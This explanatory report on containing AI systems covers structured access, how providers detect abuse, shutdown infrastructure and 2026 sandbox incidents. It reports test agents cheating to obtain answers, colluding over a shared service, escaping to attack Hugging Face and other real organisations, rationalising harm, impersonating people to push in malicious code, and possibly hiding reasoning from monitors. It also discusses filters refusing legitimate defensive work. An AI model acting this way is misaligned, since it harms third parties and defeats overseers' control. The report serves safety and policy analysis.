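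Structured access combines limits on how people use a model with limits on altering or reproducing it. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or screen out customers who want a diagnostic tool. Customers could get around either measure if they were able to retrain the model or build their own version, so the developer has to prevent that too. Shevlane thought a developer could enforce some of these limits on a customer's own computer, for example by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, but called it "an uphill struggle". The developer could not directly watch what the customer was doing.

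OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main early example of AI sold as a cloud service. OpenAI allowed customers to use it to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case about uses such as writing social media posts. It also discouraged other companies from building open-ended chatbots with the model.

One objection is that this gives a great deal of power to AI companies, which also want to make money. Shevlane answered that governments could set the rules and have developers enforce them, as they already have shops enforce the ban on selling alcohol to children. The same reasoning applies to companies that only rent out computers. They know who is paying and can turn the machines off, though they see much less of what a customer's model is doing.

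Shevlane also doubted that publishing a model spreads power. Publication lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it, and it may most benefit those who already have authority, data and money. A provider that keeps the model private could refuse to serve a government that wanted AI for political repression. But it can enforce that refusal only while the model stays on its own servers, which is why Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its restrictions inside the Pentagon.

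### How providers find abuse, and what happens after a ban

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move deeper into a computer network they had already entered. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks of accounts that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 832, since one network can include many accounts. Google also disables accounts that misuse its Gemini models, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

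Some investigations begin with a blocked request or an outside tip. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam ring that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic learned about a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project.

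Central monitoring is most useful when each request looks harmless. A China-based company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-playing service's, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. Another customer was buying technology for Russia's government and defence industry through mundane price requests and supplier searches. If either customer had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider could have noticed.

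The companies seldom say how long abuse lasted before they stopped it. When Anthropic indicates a duration, it is usually weeks. Criminals used one stolen API key, the password that lets a customer's software reach the model, for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Requests made with a stolen key are harder to spot because they seem to come from the legitimate customer. Cancelling the key also cuts off that customer until they get a new one.

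Bans often don't last. Anthropic banned the operator of the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator was back within days. The operator also changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models. Someone in Bangladesh who was mass-producing fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Google describes criminals who have fully automated the registration of new accounts, partly to take advantage of free trials.

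Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has been the hardest test of Shevlane's limits on reproduction. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 860 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer's agent could easily match. A limit on each account would therefore have done little unless Anthropic could also link the accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

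Filters made a difference in some cases. A researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because Anthropic's classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and gave up. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Filters can push people towards models that are less capable or have weaker safeguards, but this helps only while the well-guarded models are clearly better than the alternatives.

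### Abuse that nobody counts

All these figures cover only the abuse that providers detected, and nobody knows how much they missed. The 832 accounts are only the banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to analyse. A rise in bans from one year to the next may mean that customers are behaving worse or that the company has become better at catching them. Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the actors in the first half of its sample as medium risk or higher, and 56 per cent in the second half. It regards this increase as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, which is plausible, but a change in which attackers it catches could produce the same result.

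Providers can use tips from outsiders to estimate how many operations they miss. If outsiders reported 20 operations to a provider and its own systems had already flagged 15 of them, that would suggest it detects about three-quarters of the operations that outsiders can find. Its detection rate for other operations might be higher or lower. Providers could publish this comparison without revealing much about their methods.

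A provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes banning two groups of accounts that had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around the company's block on China. It adds that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves. OpenAI has no logs from those models. Google found criminals planning a mass attack that would exploit a previously unknown software flaw. It is confident that they used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't believe the model was Gemini.

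The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of copying Claude, so independent confirmation of those cases would be especially useful.

### Connections, shared machines and scattered credentials

A cloud service has to accept traffic from the public, including people who want to break in. One criminal group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt failed and that the group never entered its systems, though the group did steal API keys from another AI company. A model behind an air gap would not have faced remote attempts.

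Customers can't easily check what happens to their requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days while the customers thought Kimi was answering. One of them, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, exposed internal code and working passwords this way. A customer that runs a model's weights on its own machines knows which model it is using and where its data goes.

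Cloud customers also generally share machines, so a flaw in the logical isolation between them could expose one customer's data to another or let an agent reach someone else's systems. The flaw may affect many customers at once until the provider repairs it.

Revoking an agent's access is harder when it holds credentials on several companies' services, because the model's provider can shut off the model but can't cancel credentials that other companies issued. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used four accounts on four other services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved, which it had never intended to release, but it could only notify the companies that ran the other services about the accounts. Cutting off all the agents' access would have required action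 by at least five companies, and at first none of them knew every company involved.

Malware can also be built to recover when a provider revokes its API key. PROMPTSPY, spyware for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and follows the instructions it gets back. Its operators can replace its Gemini key remotely, so cancelling one key might stop it only until they supply another. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google has disabled the assets associated with this activity.

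### The AWS outage of October 2025

Nobody has deliberately shut down a major cloud region to stop an AI system, but an accidental outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives some idea of what such a shutdown would interrupt. InfoQ (2025) reported that the failure affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. Users lost access to ChatGPT, Snapchat, the AI search service Perplexity and the payment app Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Heise's *AWS Outage* adds that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

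The cause was a timing error. Several copies of an automated program kept a list of internet addresses up to date for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the disruption from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours.

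The most interesting fact for containment is that virtual machines that were already running kept running, while customers had trouble starting new ones. Until 1:25 a.m., many customers could not sign in to the website where they manage their machines, and some of these sign-in failures affected other regions. AWS's control system also gradually lost its connections to the physical servers. Until it reconnected to a server, it could not make changes there such as shutting down or rebooting virtual machines, according to AWS. It had reconnected to every server by 5:28 a.m.

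For part of that night, a customer with a misbehaving agent on AWS might have been unable to turn it off while it kept running. AWS staff could presumably still have cut the power to a building, but that would also have stopped everyone else's work there. A remote kill switch should not depend on the same databases and sign-in systems as the service it is supposed to stop.

AWS had restored the missing address by 2:25 a.m., but customers could not start new machines normally until 1:50 p.m. because the backlog overwhelmed other systems. Engineers had to improvise one stage of the recovery because they had no established procedure for it. Anyone deciding whether to order a deliberate shutdown would therefore know that even one lasting a few minutes could interrupt services for most of a day.

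A provider would normally have less disruptive options than turning off a region, such as banning one account or withdrawing one model, which wouldn't affect Venmo. Even that could be very disruptive because so many businesses use AI in their daily work, so *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. A regional shutdown becomes relevant if an agent has spread to machines that the provider can't identify. It might still fail if the agent had copies in other regions, just as customers with copies of their DynamoDB data elsewhere could still use them during the outage.

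### When hosted models refused to help

A customer can also lose the use of a hosted model when the provider's filters block legitimate work that resembles an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

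Hugging Face initially did not name the models that had refused. According to Fortune (2026), it identified them in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, from leaving Hugging Face's systems. The company advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model for their own machines before they need it, and says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The benefits came from controlling the model and the machines, and did not require an air gap.

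Providers can reply that central control lets them treat known defenders differently from strangers. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the intrusion and encouraged other defenders to apply. In biology, someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon can ask the same question, and a classifier can't reliably tell them apart. Anthropic therefore thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Shevlane similarly suggests that developers vet people instead of removing knowledge from the model.

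Trusted access would have helped Hugging Face more if the providers of the models it tried had approved it beforehand. A large technology company can arrange that, but a small business or a hospital may not think of applying until it is already under attack. Either would also have to send its evidence, possibly including passwords, to an outside company. Criminals want trusted access too, and Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

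Still, a provider that approves the wrong customer can withdraw the approval, whereas Z.ai could not take GLM-5.2 back from attackers who had downloaded it.

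## Incident reports and tests of software isolation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes with no direct internet connection broke into Hugging Face. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against real organisations. All three were testing how dangerous the models were, so they had removed some of the usual safeguards and were relying heavily on the test environment to contain them.

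### A sandbox with one shared service

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each sandbox was a virtual machine in the cloud that carried out the actions a model chose. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model drove most of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

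OpenAI had blocked direct internet access from the sandboxes. But agents need to install software packages, so the sandboxes could reach an internal service that stored packages and fetched new ones from the internet. The models got out through that service. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they also used the service to exchange messages, which made one agent's discovery available to the others.

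The agents went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and tasks from this group made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but some kept going for days because they expected the grading software to check their method too, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

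At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning, but so many agents were running that a few refusals made little difference.

The shared service was the difference between OpenAI's arrangement and an air gap. On an air-gapped site, staff would carry in new packages on a disk, and a model that took over the package server would gain no route to the internet. The air gap would also have to enclose the computers running the model, because a model and its sandbox exchange messages constantly. Such a site would probably have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped them from messaging each other or attacking other machines inside the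 site, and they did both.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

OpenAI also published a detailed chronology in its technical report. Most of it is based on the company's own records, though Hugging Face had independently found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began exchanging messages, then reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
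| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Found that someone had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained internet access | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Compromised Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
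| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut them out | Linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and disclosed this publicly |

On 27 June, responders could see that the agents were using the shared service to communicate and move around the network, but the advice was still to let the test run, so the failure had little to do with detection. In July, the leaders who handled the outage did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

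The agents took over the research cluster between the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests. Finding every running version of the research model took longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but then found another version and stopped it on 29 July. The US military had a similar problem in 2008, when it could not say how many computers were on its infected network. OpenAI needed ten days even though it had far fewer machines to search and owned or rented all of them.

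### What OpenAI changed

Blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient", in OpenAI's words, because the sandboxes could still reach services that had outside connections. OpenAI now puts high-risk programs behind two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. It is also restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and trying to prevent compromised programs from changing their own network limits.

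A second layer helps more when it differs from the first, as Babcock and colleagues argued. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each layer. Its chance of getting past both is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but still 1 in 100 if the same flaw opens both. The shared service was such a common flaw, since it gave every sandbox the same way around the block on internet access.

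The new arrangement is still logical isolation. Some high-risk programs may use a controlled service that supplies stored internet content. Unlike Guillotine, OpenAI's plan does not include switches that physically disconnect the cables.

Another remedy is to monitor the models' written reasoning as they work. OpenAI already did this for many training runs and for most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not for the tests that went wrong. It now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. The agents also wrote quite openly about what they were doing, and a model that learned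 to keep its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch this way.

The monitors can page staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If this rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, OpenAI would have had to pause the tests by about 12:35, five hours earlier than it did. The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, since that would depend on whether staff rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also building tools that stop every test of a given type at once, and wants to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

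OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on its latest models intended for release. It used the pause to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. By September, when it published a safety overview of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before anyone at the company can use it.

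### The same models with their usual instructions

OpenAI's customers use its models with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions, and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The ExploitGym tests used simpler versions of both. After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model would attack systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production versions of the prompt and harness could cut these attacks to less than 1 per cent of their former rate.

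The reduction was more than hundredfold, even though the measures put no new barrier between the model and the internet. This suggests that the models' behaviour depended heavily on how they interpreted their task, and that instructions are among the easiest safeguards to add. For an ordinary product, instructions may prevent more harm than a second firewall would. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined.

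A lower attack rate does not rule out attacks when a company runs a model thousands of times. If one run in ten originally attacked an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to one in 1,000. A single pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks would still have about a 59 per cent chance of including at least one attack, assuming independent runs. Agents that share their discoveries increase the risk, because one success can help all the others.

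Instructions also affect what a model is inclined to do, not what it can do. They give no protection against a thief who runs the weights with different instructions, or against a model that ignores them. Isolation should still work in those cases, but it failed in July. OpenAI's result is a good reason to use both instructions and isolation, though it came from one company's early experiments on a test it designed after the event.

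### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

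Six in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500. This isn't a failure rate for sandboxes, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a live connection, and Claude could not have attacked a real company from a properly sealed sandbox.

Anthropic attributed the incidents to a mistake in the test setup. Irregular, an outside company, ran the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it treated real companies as part of the exercise, at least at first. ABC News titled its report *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), but Anthropic says Claude used an open path and never deliberately tried to get out.

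The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system and continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. It published the package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic saw a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but rightly warned against relying on three uncontrolled cases.

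In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the models more. It described motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

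Anthropic paused outside parties' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then introduced a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It reviewed recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software, though models had used several configuration errors.

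Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a sandbox whose only external connection is to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should check that each task has a solution, because models tend to look elsewhere when they are stuck. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first is still a clear instruction if the sandbox is connected by mistake. The second would then be false, and might lead the model to conclude that nothing it finds is real.

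These rules would make a sandbox much tighter, but not air-gapped. Outside testers generally reach the model over a network. To run the test behind an air gap, the developer would have to either give the tester the weights, which puts them at greater risk of theft, or run the whole test at its own isolated site, which makes the tester less independent.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers a test in which the institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. The institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an older one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. The institute also turned off the developers' hacking filters.

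In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the activity came from one persistent Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Because the runs influenced each other, nine out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start.

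In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. This case is more relevant to air gaps than the others, because a model with no network connection would have to work through people. The maintainer was a stranger with good reason to be suspicious of unexpected code. A technician who had found a model reliable over months of work with it might be easier to persuade.

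The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual outbound data on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They were probably quicker than OpenAI partly because they had far fewer machines to deal with and because the agents had not attacked the institute's own systems.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, and none seems to have tried. This is only weak evidence that the sandboxes were strong, because an agent that already has internet access has much less reason to try to escape.

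The institute gave several causes. The task was difficult, and errors in some prompts made agents believe it had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. In some runs, however, agents went beyond their task even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

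Outside experts disagreed about how to interpret this. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of rogue AI obscures the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes, even though the developers have enormous financial incentives to prevent it.

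An experiment by Anthropic gives some support to both Mitchell and Hobbhahn. The company deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward, then tested it in simulations where another model made up the result of each action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Flawed training can therefore produce this behaviour, as Mitchell's emphasis on human decisions would suggest. But developers train models in huge numbers of environments and don't catch every flaw, so Hobbhahn may be right that the behaviour is hard to get rid of.

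### The hardest simulated network

The summer's incidents show what can go wrong in a real organisation, where people forget about a connection or misread an alert. Nobody set out to measure how often a given barrier fails, so the incidents don't provide a failure rate. A planned test can provide one, but only for the network and rules that the testers chose.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

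GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated equipment problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with a lower bound of about 74 per cent, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

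Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the task easier. The models ran without their hacking safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave them a head start. The missing security team matters a good deal for containment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the attack in the first hour would have had time to disconnect something. OpenAI's responders took slightly longer than that run to begin stopping the tests on 19 July. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that, despite the easier conditions, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now.

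Zero Energy tests whether a model can break into a company, not whether it can escape a sandbox, but both involve finding a path through connected machines that software is supposed to keep apart. Operators who rely on firewalls and virtual machines to contain a model like GPT-6.2 Astra should therefore take the result seriously.

A model's failure to solve an isolation test is much weaker evidence of safety than a success is of danger. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet its agents had taken part in the real attack on Hugging Face five months earlier. In that attack, they worked with a different model and used a shared message channel and a service that OpenAI had left accessible. A developer that used the Zero Energy result to decide how much isolation GPT-5.6 Sol needed could have chosen too little.

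None of these incidents or tests involved a true air gap. They are evidence against logical isolation, especially when sandboxes share a service that has an outside connection, but they don't show how well physical separation would work. Unlike Zero Energy, a useful test of an air gap would need staff who use the model every day and carry its work out on disks, and would measure what they could be induced to take with them.

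## Legal and engineering studies of physical shutdown

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American law would let officials cut the electricity to an AI system that has escaped its deployer's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully, although most people assume that someone could still turn off the power if every software barrier failed.

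The paper covers data centres in the United States that run trained AI models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those used for training.

### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

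| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect problems | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
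| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the company that hosts the servers | Many private parties must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

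Some shutdown steps have already proved difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used accounts on four outside services that only those services could close, and the company took ten days to find the last running version of its research model.

According to Colgan and colleagues, the upper rungs could fail in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating autonomously. The system may have used the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. All four would be unlikely to happen at once by chance, but a capable system could cause them deliberately by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order a shutdown. Chalmers worried that an AI might persuade people to release it, and persuading them to wait another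 day before switching it off is probably easier.

In the paper's main example, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's account and gives the firm false logs. The developer can't stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over the fine-tuned model or its hardware.

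Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately serious case because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. In a moderately serious case, a utility's lawyers would probably want to see the authority for an order before anyone cut the power.

The damage from a shutdown depends on how much someone turns off, so each step down the ladder does not necessarily do more damage than the one before. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also sort kill switches by level, from physical infrastructure to software and communications, and find narrow and broad options at each. An operator can block one network address or many, and can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the entire building. Withdrawing a popular model from all its customers, on the third rung, could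 therefore cause much more disruption than cutting the power to one small site, on the sixth.

CSET advises matching the shutdown measure to the incident. A provider can stop a malicious customer by blocking an address or withdrawing access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures, each controlled by a different company. Before issuing an order, an official therefore needs to find out where the incident is coming from and the least disruptive measure that would stop it. The official also needs to know who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

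Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when instruments detect dangerous conditions. Plant engineers know where the process is and which valve stops it, but an official dealing with an escaped AI agent may not know where it is running or how to stop it.

### Batteries and generators

Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. When the grid fails, batteries supply power immediately until diesel generators start, and the generators can run for as long as someone keeps delivering fuel. If a utility cuts the power from outside the building to stop a rogue agent, these backup systems will keep the equipment running.

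Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024 a transmission line failed in Northern Virginia, causing what Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, describes as a 1.5-gigawatt near blackout. Reuters (2025) traced the fault to a failed surge protector near Fairfax, after which data centres across the area disconnected from the grid at the same time. A year later, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. Gottlieb cites Virginia's environmental agency as saying that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days. An AI agent running in one of those data centres would have had days to copy itself elsewhere, provided the network connection still worked.

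Disconnecting data centres can also endanger other customers' electricity supply. Supply has to match demand closely, so when a large load disconnects, grid operators must quickly reduce supply to avoid damaging power plants. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator sets the danger threshold at a sudden loss of about 2,600 megawatts of demand. A single building uses far less, but if officials didn't know which building held the agent and cut off a whole cluster, they could cause a regional blackout.

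Some planned data centres will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects whose main power supply is on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Cutting their grid connections would do little to shut them down. Officials could try to stop the fuel supply instead, but this may be slow to take effect if a site has backup generators. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators.

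The federal government already has an emergency power over how data centres get their electricity, but it was not meant for shutting them down. In the summer of 2026, the Energy Department allowed grid operators to direct large users to switch to their own generators during heat waves, according to Spotlight PA (2026), and the operators identified data centres among those users. Such an order reduces demand on the grid while the data centres keep running.

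The best place to cut the power is inside the building, between the batteries and the servers. The data centre's operator controls that point, so the fourth rung of the ladder may be more effective than the sixth. Staff at an air-gapped site can reach the right switch if they are willing to use it, but an official with authority only over the utility can't.

### What American officials can order

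Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could make a shutdown order fail, including backup power, the difficulty of finding where the agent is physically running, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to apply it.

American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the people who wrote the rules did not have in mind a computing facility where autonomous activity could affect people thousands of miles away.

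Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. A judge could order the data centre's operator, which can deal with the batteries and generators, to shut the site down. But Heatmap News notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere before the process is complete. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

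The finding concerns legal authority, so it doesn't show what people would do. A worried data centre operator might turn off its machines after one phone call from the government. But officials need legal powers mainly for cases where a company disputes the danger or stands to lose a lot of money.

### The race between shutdown and copying

Even a lawful order to a willing operator can arrive too late. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, because pulling the plug is unlikely to work on the others. Their condition amounts to an inequality:

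time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to re-establish elsewhere

The measured time starts when the system begins trying to move. The time to decide includes any court hearing. The time to act runs until the last processor stops, including any hours or days on backup power.

A system confined to one known site, with one terabyte of weights and an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, would need about 93 days to copy its weights out over the network. Staff might need three days to notice, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July 2026, and a judge might take four days to issue an order. If officials could cut only the grid connection, the site might then run for another three days on generators. The shutdown would take ten days in total and still succeed 83 days before the copying could finish.

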